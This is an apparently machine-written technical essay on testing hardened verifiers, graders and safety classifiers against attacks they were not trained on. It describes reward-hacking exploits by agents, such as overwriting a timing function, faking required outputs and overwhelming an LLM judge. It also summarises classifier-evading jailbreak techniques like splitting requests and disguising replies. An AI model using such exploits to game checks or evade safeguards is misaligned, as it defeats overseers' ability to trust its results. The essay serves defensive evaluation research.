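# Testing hardened verifiers against attacks and adversaries they were not trained on

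## What a hardened verifier is and what its training record cannot show

A verifier is a model or program that judges whether an answer, proof, action or message is acceptable. AI developers use verifiers mainly in training, where the verdicts can serve as another model's reward, and in deployment, where a verifier can sit between a model and its users and block anything unacceptable. Verifiers make mistakes in both settings, and an attacker can deliberately cause some of them. Developers respond by hardening the verifier. They collect outputs that fooled it, retrain or patch it against them, and repeat until the attacks mostly fail. The hardened verifier may resist new attacks as well, or it may have learned to catch little more than the attacks it encountered during hardening, and the hardening process alone doesn't show which.

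Verifiers are built in different ways. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained small language models to grade solutions to grade-school word problems. A second model, the prover, wrote the solutions. In one of the main runs, the prover had about a thousand times the verifier's pretraining compute. The verifier scored how convincing each solution was, and because the problems had known answers, the researchers could compare the score with whether the solution was correct.

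A verifier can also be an ordinary test script. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) studied tasks for software agents. Each task consists of a written instruction, a reference solution and scripts that assign the reward. On the benchmark KernelBench, an agent must write correct, fast code for a graphics processor, and the script times the code with a standard Python function. The agent can overwrite that function to always return zero, which makes the script report an infinite speed-up for unoptimised code.

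The third example, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), is a pair of language models that Anthropic fine-tuned to guard a chatbot. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the reply as the chatbot produces it and cuts it off once a harm score passes a threshold. A list of written rules, called the constitution, defines what counts as harmful. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals.

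### Soundness and completeness

A verifier can fail by false acceptance, when it passes something wrong or forbidden, or by false rejection, when it turns down something correct or permitted. In the theory of interactive proofs, a verifier that avoids false acceptance is called sound, and one that avoids false rejection is called complete. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definitions for a yes-or-no problem. A verifier is sound if no prover can trick it into "yes" when the correct answer is "no". It is complete if some prover can always convince it of "yes" when "yes" is correct.

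One good prover is enough to establish completeness, but soundness is a claim about every possible prover, including those nobody has built. Even ten thousand failed attacks do not prove soundness, because a single successful one would refute it.

No neural network meets the strict standard, so Kirchner and colleagues use a relaxed one. The verifier must accept most correct solutions from a helpful prover, and rarely accept wrong solutions that an adversary from the same model family finds with limited optimisation. A claim that a verifier is sound in this sense is definite only if it specifies the optimisation budget and the class of attackers.

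Completeness matters because a verifier can be sound simply by rejecting everything. Sharma and colleagues report that their improved classifiers raised refusals on real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues checked each patch only against the reference solution, so the patches silently blocked a legitimate PyTorch function for loading compiled code along with the real exploits. A lower attack success rate is not an improvement if it comes from rejecting legitimate inputs, so every figure for false acceptances should be reported with one for false rejections.

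### One round of hardening

Each round begins with an attack by the in-loop adversary, the attacker whose attacks are used in the hardening. In the mathematics experiment, this adversary is a sneaky prover. The researchers prompt the same language model to be either helpful or sneaky, and in the sneaky role, reinforcement learning rewards it for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. For the test scripts, the adversary is a language model instructed to earn full reward without doing the task. It gets up to three tries per round and is shown its earlier failures. For the classifiers, Sharma and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques (ways of prompting a model past its safeguards) and asked it to write new attacks.

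The next step is to label the accepted outputs, because not all of them are successful attacks. The mathematics team used a program to compare each final answer with the known one. Agents' work is harder to label. Zhong and colleagues told three frontier models to cheat on 1,968 tasks, and 4,848 runs passed the test scripts. A language-model judge classed 75% of these runs as cheating and judged that the agent had done the task in the rest.

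Then the developers change the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues retrain theirs from the same starting weights in every round and change only the training data, replacing part of it with solutions from the newest provers. If the verifier is a test script, developers patch it instead. In the loop that Zhong and colleagues built, a "fixer" model edits the script to block the exploit, and the edit is kept only if a "solver" model or a reference solution still passes. The changed verifier then faces the next attack. Their loop ends after ten rounds, or earlier if the attacker fails three times in a row, at which point they declare the task "robust against the current hacker", a claim limited to the attacker used in the loop.

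Hardening produces a verifier and a record of attack success rates. A rate may be the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded, and the two can differ widely. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol cheated successfully in 43.5% of attempts but on 68.6% of tasks when tested on unhardened tasks from Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line problems. The rates below are shares of attempts.

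### Three explanations of a falling attack success rate

If the attack success rate falls round after round, the verifier may have learned to tell right answers from wrong ones where it could not before. It may instead have learned only the particular attacks, and would still accept a wrong answer of a kind it has not seen. Or the verifier may have changed very little while the attacker got worse.

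An invented example shows how alike these can look. A verifier grades solutions to word problems, and the wrong solutions are of three kinds: unit slips, which confuse minutes with hours partway through; misreadings, which answer a slightly different question; and gibberish. At first the verifier accepts 40% of unit slips, 40% of misreadings and no gibberish. The in-loop adversary makes 1,000 attempts per round. It starts with only unit slips and never discovers misreadings.

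| What happened over four rounds | False acceptances per 1,000 attempts | Unit slips the final verifier accepts | Misreadings the final verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier learned to check the reasoning | 400, 200, 100, 50 | 5% | 5% |
| The verifier learned to spot unit slips | 400, 200, 100, 50 | 5% | 40% |
| The adversary drifted into gibberish | 400, 200, 100, 50 | 40% | 40% |

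In the last row, the verifier stays the same while the adversary's unit slips fall from 1,000 to 500, 250 and then 125, with gibberish replacing the rest. Taking 40% of each number gives 400, 200, 100 and 50, the same falling series.

The arithmetic behind the table is a weighted average. If m is the share of attempts that belong to one family of errors and a is the verifier's false acceptance rate on that family, the attack success rate is the sum of m × a over all families. This sum can fall for three reasons: the verifier learns the distinction between correct and incorrect answers, which lowers a for every family; it learns the attacks, which lowers a only where m was large; or the attacker is failing, which shifts m towards families where a was already low. The training curve records only the sum, and real runs can mix all three causes, which makes them even harder to separate.

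A developer who kept the attacks and read them would notice the gibberish but could not tell the first two rows apart. The record contains no misreadings, so m is zero and the loop yields no information about a. Telling those rows apart requires misreadings from outside the loop. Ruling out a weaker attacker requires matching attackers and verifiers from different rounds against each other.

Real hardening runs show signs of both unwelcome explanations. One task in the audit by Zhong and colleagues asked for a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. Agents faked it in three unrelated ways: they installed empty packages under the right names, started a dummy process with the right label, or replaced the query tool with a script that printed the three resolutions. A patch that checks whether the query tool is genuine leaves the other two open. The benchmark paper *Gaia2* (2026)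 reports a case from live training in which an agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model judge and led it to accept wrong results. The developers added a style check, and the hacking stopped in follow-up runs. A style check may well block this exploit and its near relatives, but it does not make the judge better at deciding whether the task was done. The end of the hacking therefore fits "learned the attack" at least as well as "learned the distinction".

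A verifier can also seem to get stronger because its attacker is getting worse, and Kirchner and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results. Their sneaky prover needed more and more training steps per round to find convincing wrong solutions. The verifier may have improved, but the same model also played the helpful prover under a different prompt, and training it to give correct solutions may have made it worse at producing convincing wrong ones. They call the cause unclear and went on to train separate sneaky provers to check.

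Zeng and colleagues' results show how much a verifier's measured robustness depends on the attacker used to test it. Before any patching, they moved the grading of each Terminal Bench task into a separate sandbox and copied in only the agent's output files. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell from 88.2% to 3.9% with hints about publicly documented exploits and from 43.5% to 19.9% without hints, but rose from 82.4% to 89.9% with access to the verifier's source code. Anyone who tracked only the hinted attacker would have thought the problem nearly solved. After the change, the hints apparently hurt the model's performance, since it succeeded more often without them. Zeng and colleagues suggest that fixed guidance loses its relevance when the environment changes.

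### The prover's tell

Anil and colleagues gave an early argument that high accuracy in training does not show that a verifier is good, even though a good verifier would be expected to reach it. In their setting, a verifier and a prover learn together, and the verifier may become accurate by detecting the prover's "tell", a poker term for a mannerism that reveals a player's hand. The prover's messages might be a little longer when it argues for a wrong answer, or favour certain phrases. A verifier trained to predict correctness will use any such feature that is easier to learn than checking the proof, and its accuracy will then hold only for that prover. Anil and colleagues also wanted the protocol to hold against provers more capable than the one in training, which accuracy against the training prover cannot establish. They proposed freezing the verifier and continuing to optimise against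 it, so that it can no longer learn each new mannerism as it appears.

Learning a tell is a special case of learning the attacks, and a rather bad one, because the tell may have nothing to do with the error. It also threatens completeness, because the verifier will reject correct work from an honest solver who happens to write like the sneaky prover.

Kirchner and colleagues later found that solutions do develop tells that reveal which role wrote them. In their training data, helpful solutions were mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly wrong, so a verifier could do well by identifying the role. To see how easy that was, they trained a very small discriminator to guess the role. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random solution from one role above a random one from the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was close to 1 by the end of the first round, but stayed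 near 0.5 throughout the last. When the prover's reward instead put correctness or incorrectness ahead of being convincing, the roles were easy to separate in every round.

The drop to 0.5 means that the later verifiers could not rely on a simple surface feature to identify the sneaky prover. A verifier larger than the discriminator could still detect a subtler one.

### Why a verifier's weak points get found

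The explanation behind a 5% false acceptance rate matters because bad outputs don't arrive at random. If they did, the verifier would accept about 5% of them whichever explanation was correct. But a model in training moves towards whatever the verifier rewards, and a person trying to get past a safeguard repeats what works. In the terms used above, they choose m and put it where a is highest. For the verifier in the second row of the table, the relevant rate is then closer to 40% than to 5%.

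Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning and concluded that the harm from an error depends less on its rate than on whether the model in training can find and reproduce it. In one controlled arithmetic experiment they report, a verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the trained model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the verifier was clean. A flaw whose trigger worked only half the time was not exploited. They also describe a judge that its developers had hardened against a set of deceptive tokens, but a new search found other tokens that fooled it in 8.75% to 31% of cases.

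A short, simple search can be enough to exploit a verifier. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a procedure proposed 16 small changes to a program at each step and kept the one the verifier scored highest. Against a frozen learned verifier, it reached the maximum score within about 15 steps, while the programs' true quality stalled at 0.178. The same procedure raised true quality to 0.869 against a sound verifier, so the problem was the verifier, not the search. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a milder case from reinforcement learning, in which one deliberately flawed verifier gave credit only for recall. The model began citing more features in its answers, and its reward ended at 0.974. An exact verifier scored the same answers at 0.692, down from 0.731 at the start of training.

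Agreement with human labels on a fixed test set also does not show whether a verifier will withstand attacks it was not trained on. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, notes that these agreement rates are measured without anyone searching for outputs that the verifier scores highly, and that training a policy against a verifier changes the data the verifier later receives.

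People put the same pressure on safeguards. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of Anthropic's classifiers, and none found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) retested the previous generation of the design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found two classes of attack that evaded it. One split a harmful request into pieces scattered through harmless text. The other disguised the reply so that it looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the prompt, even though Sharma and colleagues had trained their input classifier to block prompts that set up coded communication.

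## Stating the claim to be tested

To test the claim that a verifier is robust, the tester must first specify what counts as a break, who the attacker is, what the attacker can see, and what resources the attacker may use. Security researchers call these conditions a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The developer can dismiss any successful attack as one the verifier was never meant to stop, and a critic can "break" any verifier by tampering with its weights. Once the threat model is fixed, the developer has to accept a successful attack that falls within it as a refutation. An attack outside it does not refute the claim, though it may be well worth knowing about.

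A break is a confirmed false acceptance, but that definition doesn't settle which solutions count as wrong. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts reviewed 137 proofs written in ordinary language and found that 56 were fully correct, 57 had at least one false step, and 24 had only correct steps but were incomplete. A grader that passes those 24 has made either 24 false acceptances or none, depending on whether incomplete proofs count as wrong. An attack's success can also be judged over many solutions instead of one. Kirchner and colleagues counted an attack as successful once 95% of the sneaky prover's solutions were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. A verifier can accept quite a few wrong solutions before it fails by that standard.

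The attacker may be a fixed list of old attacks, a model trained to attack, or a person. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes a range of access from white-box, where the attacker sees everything including the weights, through grey-box and black-box, to no-box, where the attacker sees nothing. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends that the attacker at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the system. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) let their attackers run a Go program's network on any position but not read its weights.

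Researchers disagree about how to treat the attacker's compute. Tseng and colleagues use the compute needed to train a winning attacker as one measure of robustness. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, give the attacker ample compute because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. Either choice is workable if the claim states the compute budget. But testers can't compare attack success rates obtained under different threat models, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out for attacks on robots.

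A claim that fixes all four, and adds a limit on false rejections, has this form:

> [Attacker] can see [access] and uses at most [budget]. Against this attacker, the verifier accepts wrong work in at most [share] of [attempts or tasks], at a setting where it rejects at most [share] of correct work. [Method] determines which work is wrong.

For a proof grader, with invented numbers, it might read:

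> A prover from the same model family as the grader trains against it for 8,000 steps, with access to the grader's scores but not its weights, and then submits 20 proofs for each of 500 new olympiad problems. At a threshold where it rejects at most 5% of correct proofs, the grader accepts a wrong proof on at most 2% of these problems. A proof is wrong if two mathematicians who do not know the grader's verdict agree that a step is false or that a necessary step is missing.

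If a prover trained for 30,000 steps gets through on 10% of the problems, the claim still stands. It just doesn't cover that prover.

### Confirming a break

The tester needs a way to determine, independently of the verifier, whether an accepted output was wrong. The easiest way is to compare it with a known answer. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a grading model that does this for final answers to olympiad problems. Measured against human graders, it passed 1 of 275 wrong answers and failed 8 of 525 correct ones. But a flawed proof can end in the right number, and answer keys contain mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, are wrong. In another study they review, 16.4% of the answers that the researchers had considered wrong were correct. If a verifier rightly accepts such an answer, the tester will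 mistakenly record a break.

A tester can also plant errors in proofs, and so know in advance which proofs are wrong. In *Theoria* (2026), a verifier that checks each step of an argument caught 90 of 95 proofs with planted errors, while a model that judged each proof as a whole caught 79. These labels are more reliable than most, but an attacker looking for weak points might choose different errors from the ones the tester planted.

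Formal checking requires translating the proof into a language such as Lean, in which a small trusted program can check every step. The program certifies only the formal version, so the translation is the least reliable step. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tested seven translating models and found that they tend to prove the theorem their own way instead of following the given proof. If the translator repairs a false step, a real break goes uncounted. Formal checking can also make the opposite mistake, as when the *LeanSide* system marked 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error.

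Expert graders remain the standard for proofs, provided they have enough time. Kirchner and colleagues found that time-limited contractors became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, but this was a pilot study with design flaws, which the team acknowledges.

Judging models are cheaper and less reliable. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, five models sorted 1,000 solutions into four classes of quality. The best agreed with the human grade 54% of the time, against about 25% for guessing, though models newer than these 2025 ones may well do better. Another grader, which also saw a reference solution and marking guidelines, reached a correlation of 0.93 with human grades on hard problems, but that figure compares averages over 30 problems, in which individual errors partly cancel. Confirming a break depends on a single verdict. The judge should also come from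 a different model family than the attacker. A grader built on OpenAI's o3 model, described in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), made more errors on o3's solutions than on those of other models.

If the tester counts a task as broken when the judge confirms any one attempt, the chance of a false break grows with the number of attempts. Suppose the verifier never fails, but the judge wrongly reports a break in one attempt out of 1,000. After 1,000 independent attempts on a task, the chance of at least one reported break is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

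*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect in research on jailbreaks, where one popular attack makes up to 10,000 tries per request. People checked 6,642 replies that a judging model had classed as harmful and, by the paper's counts, confirmed only 1,437 of them. (The percentages printed beside these counts appear to be swapped.) The paper corrects for this by multiplying the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported breaks that people confirm. If the judge reports success in 40% of attempts and its precision is 0.5, the corrected rate is 20%. This removes false alarms from the rate but doesn't add the breaks that the judge missed. To estimate those, people also have to read a sample of the attempts that the judge classed as failures.

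The attacker should never see the judge's verdicts, because an attack optimised on them may fool the judge instead of the verifier. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule this out.

### Random and systematic errors

Gupta and Joshi conclude that an error does more harm if a model can find and reproduce it. Their conclusion builds on the distinction between random and systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026). A verifier's errors are random if the chance of error depends only on whether the output is right or wrong. They are systematic if the chance also depends on some other property, such as a keyword, the format or closeness to the right answer. An attacker can learn to produce that property, whereas random errors have no pattern to learn.

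During training, random verifier errors weaken the incentive to be correct but don't reverse it as long as the false acceptance rate p and the false rejection rate q add up to less than 1. A wrong output earns an average reward of p and a correct one earns 1 − q, so being correct is worth 1 − p − q more. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the flips. However, another model collapsed at 30%.

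When a verifier's errors are systematic, p changes as the model learns. Egashira and colleagues built a verifier for arithmetic that accepted wrong answers if they were close enough to the true value. Its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. They then halved the accepted range by keeping only the part above or only the part below the true value. This lowered the initial error rate, but the trained models were worse, probably because the reward now pushed them consistently towards overestimates or underestimates.

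Training an attacker against the frozen verifier can show whether the verifier's errors are random or systematic, which a test on a fixed set of outputs can't do. The share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts stays the same if the errors are random, and rises if they are systematic and the attacker can find the trigger. Ordinary sampling also rarely finds rare triggers. Carlini and colleagues note that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases.

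An attacker can also exploit random errors by trying repeatedly. If the verifier errs independently on each attempt, a 5% false acceptance rate gives an attacker with 20 tries a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer accepted. The budget in the claim therefore has to include the number of tries per task.

### Degrees of holding out

The word "held out" covers tests of very different strength. The table runs roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

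| What is new in the test | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | The verifier did not just memorise the hardening problems | Whether it learned more than the attacks it saw |
| Samples from a known attacker | It can handle that attacker's output in general | Whether it relies on that attacker's tell |
| Attack families | Some protection carries over to errors with another mechanism | Families the tester did not include, and attackers that adapt |
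| Newly trained attackers | This training method finds no weak point within this budget | Other methods and longer training |
| Attack algorithms | The result does not depend on one method's blind spots | More capable attackers |
| Stronger models | The protection extends beyond the in-loop adversary's ability | Still stronger models, and ideas that models miss |
| People | It withstands attackers who can study it and change their approach | People with more time, skill or motivation |

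Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover and the verifier on separate halves of their problems, a safeguard that belongs in the first row. The sneaky provers they trained separately belong in the fourth row.

The largest step is from the third row to the fourth, because a newly trained attacker can respond to the finished verifier. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to attacks that do not adapt "necessary but not sufficient". Results from Nasr and colleagues support this. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

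The order is not strict. Simple algorithms have broken image classifiers far more effectively than people could, but people often do better than algorithms against language models. A verifier that withstands human attackers may still fail against an automated search, so a tester who has the resources for several rows should run them all. A pass in any row counts only if the same attack succeeds against a verifier known to be weak.

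### Measuring false rejections alongside

The template begins with a limit on false rejections because a verifier that rejects everything would pass every test in the table. Gupta and Joshi cite a model for scoring mathematics that would look excellent if judged only by the 2.0% of wrong solutions it accepted, but it also rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

To compare two verifiers that give scores, the tester runs both on the same correct work and sets each threshold so that both reject the same share of it, say 5%. The tester then runs the attacks, since an attacker adapts to the threshold it has to clear. Suppose verifier A accepts 3% of attacks and rejects 12% of correct work, while verifier B accepts 6% and rejects 5%. These figures do not show which is better. If A accepts 9% of attacks when its threshold is loosened to reject only 5% of correct work, then B is better at that setting.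 The ranking may reverse at another setting, so the tester should use a false rejection rate that the application can tolerate. If a verifier only answers yes or no, but its answers vary between runs, the tester can run it several times and vary how many acceptances to require.

The sample of correct work should be chosen as carefully as the attacks. One test set in *Theoria* included six sound proofs, and the verifier rejected none of them. A verifier that rejects 30% of sound proofs would also get that result about 12% of the time. The sample should include unusual work. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common answer checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of mathematically identical rewrites of the right answer. The sample should also include correct work in the attacker's style, to expose a verifier that has learned only to recognize that style.

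### What to seal, and who should hold it

The tester should settle all of this before hardening begins. A developer who has already seen results can choose the definition, threshold or budget that makes the results look best, perhaps without noticing. The claim can be public, but the tester should seal the test problems and their answers, the sample of correct work, the judge's instructions, and the held-out attack families, including their names. A developer who knows the name of a family can write training examples for it.

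The holder should be someone who takes no part in the hardening and has no stake in its success, preferably outside the organisation. The developers hand over a frozen verifier and get back only the overall rates, because if they could read the accepted attacks, they could patch them one by one. Using the overall rates to choose among versions would also be a form of training, so the developers should pick the final version before the sealed test.

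Carlini and colleagues say that any secret a defence relies on must be easy to replace if it leaks, and that nobody should be able to extract it through queries. Both conditions suit a sealed test. The holder therefore needs a way to produce fresh problems, and should limit how often developers can submit a verifier, because a test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Only the test material should be secret. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, so a verifier that resists attacks only while its design is hidden has not passed.

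## Training a fresh adversary against the finished verifier

A fresh adversary is an attacker that the tester trains after hardening has ended, against a verifier that no longer changes. The test runs in this order:

1. Freeze the verifier.
2. Choose the model that the attacker starts from.
3. Choose the attacker's reward.
4. Set its budget.
5. Train it against the frozen verifier.
6. Confirm that the accepted outputs are wrong.
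7. Repeat with other random seeds and other starting points.

The tester should also run the same attack on a verifier known to be weak, as a positive control.

Freezing has to cover everything that affects a verdict, including the weights, the prompt, the threshold and any code that processes the input or the score. Anil and colleagues attacked their frozen verifier by training the prover further and by using a powerful optimiser to directly adjust the prover's messages, which were lists of numbers. Text is harder to adjust directly, so attacks on language-model verifiers mostly rely on training or search.

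### What a trained attacker measures

The argument for freezing the verifier comes from game theory. Suppose the verifier first commits to a rule for judging, and the prover then picks its best response, the strategy that does best against that rule. A verifier that anticipates this does best with a rule that no prover can beat. Anil and colleagues proved that if the problem is revealed only after the verifier has committed, the equilibria of this game are exactly the sound and complete protocols. The result fails if the prover has to commit first, because the verifier can then adapt to whatever the prover does, and the prover's best option is to send messages that carry no information.

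Solving the verifier-first game directly takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues updated the two players in alternation instead. This method looks for a point where neither player gains by changing alone, but some such points are useless, such as one where the verifier ignores the prover. They then froze the verifier and trained the prover against it to check whether the verifier also holds up against a best response.

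Let S(a, v) be the success rate of attacker a against verifier v. The verifier's exploitability is the highest value of S(a, v) over all attackers that the threat model allows. The tester trains one of these attackers and measures its success rate, which is a lower bound on exploitability. A high rate refutes a claim of robustness, but a low rate may only mean that the attacker is much weaker than the best one allowed.

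Researchers who study games have the same difficulty. Computing an exact best response requires working through the whole game tree, which is impossible in large games, so Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained an approximate one with search and reinforcement learning. In small games its result converged to the exact value, and in large games it learned to exploit an AlphaZero-style agent, which learns by playing against itself. Testers can't compute the exact value for a language-model verifier, so they can't make the same comparison to see how far short their attacker falls.

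Lower bounds are also a poor basis for ranking verifiers. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) measured how exploitable agents for the board game Diplomacy were, using both a quick exploiter built from a few samples and the best exploiter found for each agent. Agents from two of the new training methods were less exploitable than an agent trained by imitation when tested with the quick exploiter, but the difference was less clear with the best exploiters. If an attack succeeds against one verifier in 2% of attempts and against another in 6%, it may just be better suited to the second.

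### Where the attacker starts

An attacker that starts from random weights has learned nothing from earlier attacks. This works for small tasks, such as those of Anil and colleagues, but a network that can't yet write a sentence will never get a false proof accepted, and we learn nothing about the verifier from its failure. For language, the nearest equivalent is a pretrained model that has never been trained against any version of the verifier. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, restart their attacker from such a base model in every round.

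Starting the fresh adversary from the final checkpoint of the in-loop adversary takes the least compute, because that model already writes persuasive wrong answers. But it has learned to produce the attacks that hardening was meant to stop, and further training may only produce variations of them. An early checkpoint has some of the same skill and is less specialized in those attacks. It was still trained in the loop, though, so it can't entirely replace a base model as a starting point.

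Two results from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) suggest how much an attacker's initial behavior can affect the outcome of training. Before reinforcement learning began, the models exploited the verifier in 56.2% of their responses in one setting and 61.2% in another. A training run of only 320 sampled responses raised those shares to 97.8% and 99.5%. An attacker that already uses an exploit needs very little training to rely on it, so it may never try another.

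The other result, from a study that Gupta and Joshi review, is less clear-cut. Models in the study could overwrite the script that tested their code. Researchers first trained six models on example runs, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Without the examples, two of eight learned to cheat. The study tested too few models to show that the examples made cheating more likely, but it shows that most models can miss an exploit that others find.

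### What the attacker is rewarded for

Kirchner and colleagues trained their separate sneaky provers with three different rewards. In the table, V is the verifier's score for a solution, and V′ is that score minus the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem.

| Reward | For a wrong solution | For a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance alone | V | V |
| Wrongness first | V | −2 |
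| Acceptance first | V′ if above zero, otherwise −1 | −V′ if above zero, otherwise −1 |

Rewarding an attacker for acceptance alone requires no answer key, and it resembles the pressure a verifier faces when developers use it to train a model. This reward can be enough to expose a bad verifier. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, and all five seeds changed in the same direction. But an attacker can also earn this reward by solving the problem. If a capable model does so, the tester learns little about how the verifier handles wrong answers. For this reward, Kirchner and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the prover's accuracy had fallen below 20%.

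Rewarding the attacker only for wrong answers that the verifier accepts prevents it from earning reward by answering correctly, and is the better choice when the claim is about soundness. However, the attacker then needs the right answer in order to avoid it. Kim and Lee provide that answer, and penalise both correct answers and wrong answers that score at or below the average for their group.

The order of priorities in the attacker's reward also matters. When Kirchner and colleagues put wrongness first during hardening, the sneaky prover quickly became wrong but only slowly became convincing. Their acceptance-first reward avoids this by giving every unconvincing solution the same penalty, whether or not it is correct. That reward gave better results in the hardening loop, but it makes sense to test with both because the attacker develops differently under each.

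Many tasks have no answer key, so something else has to judge the quality of responses while the attacker trains. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes a method for such tasks called Adv-RM, which trains an attacker to write low-quality responses that a reward model scores highly. A judge not used in training should confirm the breaks. With proofs, the tester can sometimes avoid relying on a judge by altering a theorem so that it is false, since any accepted proof of it is then a break.

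### Budget and repetition

The claim sets the attack budget the verifier must withstand, but the tester should exceed that budget at least once to see whether the attack was still improving. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of an optimisation but not 1,000. Attacks that see only a model's outputs often need far more queries than attacks that use its internals. Nasr and colleagues give the example of a widely used jailbreak search that makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to find a suffix of 20 tokens (word fragments).

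One training run is too few because the results of reinforcement learning vary by chance. If each run has a one-in-four chance of finding a flaw, three independent runs all miss it 42% of the time. But the best score from many runs overstates the attacker's strength, because it is partly luck. The tester should therefore choose the attacker on practice problems and measure it once on the sealed ones.

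Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attacks example by example, so that an image counts as broken if any attack breaks it. This gives a tighter lower bound than any single attack. But each added attack uses more tries, so if the claim limits the number of tries per task, the report should give the combined figure alongside the best single attacker's result, not instead of it.

### Why a failed attack can mislead

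The simplest reason for a fresh adversary to fail is too little training. Testers can check for this by plotting its success against training steps until the curve levels off, then doubling the number of steps. Even after that, success can still rise. Gupta and Joshi describe cases in which a model tried to tamper with its verifier, failed, stopped trying for a while and later succeeded, most readily when reward was hard to earn honestly.

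Many training methods compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce the better ones, so the attacker gets no training signal when every attempt earns the same reward. If a verifier accepts one wrong answer in 1,000 and the attacker makes eight attempts per problem, all eight fail 99.2% of the time. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a reward based only on the final outcome gave no signal on 137 of 150 steps, compared with 11 and 24 steps in two runs with an exact reward for the reasoning. The tester should record the share of steps without a signal. If it is high, the tester could use the verifier's score instead of its yes-or-no verdict, sample more attempts, or start from a model whose attacks sometimes succeed.

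Poor exploration is harder to notice because training can look normal while the attacker keeps refining one unpromising idea. To detect it, the tester needs a different search method, even a crude one. Carlini and colleagues suggest random sampling. If it finds breaks that the main attack missed, the main attack needs improvement. They also suggest restarting a search from at least ten random points. For text, the tester can do the equivalent with little compute by sampling repeatedly from a model that has not been trained to attack the verifier.

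A defence can also hide the information an attack needs without fixing the verifier's errors. The best evidence for this comes from image classifiers.

### The lesson of the image defences

An attacker who has an image classifier's weights can compute its gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make a mistake more likely. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference and found that seven of them appeared robust because they spoiled the gradient. Some used an operation with no usable derivative. Others added randomness, or ran such a long chain of computation that the gradient vanished or became enormous.

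The researchers adapted their attack to each cause. Where an operation had no usable derivative, they ran it normally but used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. They averaged the gradient over many random draws to handle randomness, and rewrote the problem to avoid the long chains. These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. A defence based on adversarial training (training on attacks that are recomputed as the model changes) did not hide its gradient and kept 47% accuracy on small colour images.

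The same paper lists five warning signs:

- A one-step attack beats one that takes many steps.
- An attack without access to the weights beats one with access.
- An attack that may change the image without limit still fails sometimes.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

Each sign means that an attacker with an advantage did no better than one without it. The same reasoning applies to language models. When Zeng and colleagues' attacker did worse with hints than without them, its low success rate with hints was due to the hints.

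These checks catch real mistakes. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) re-examined a defence called Sabre, which broke after one line of its code was fixed. The original evaluation had shown a warning sign, because the classifier was more accurate against a 100-step attack than against a one-step attack. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs do not cover every case of hidden gradients, so they aren't a conclusive test.

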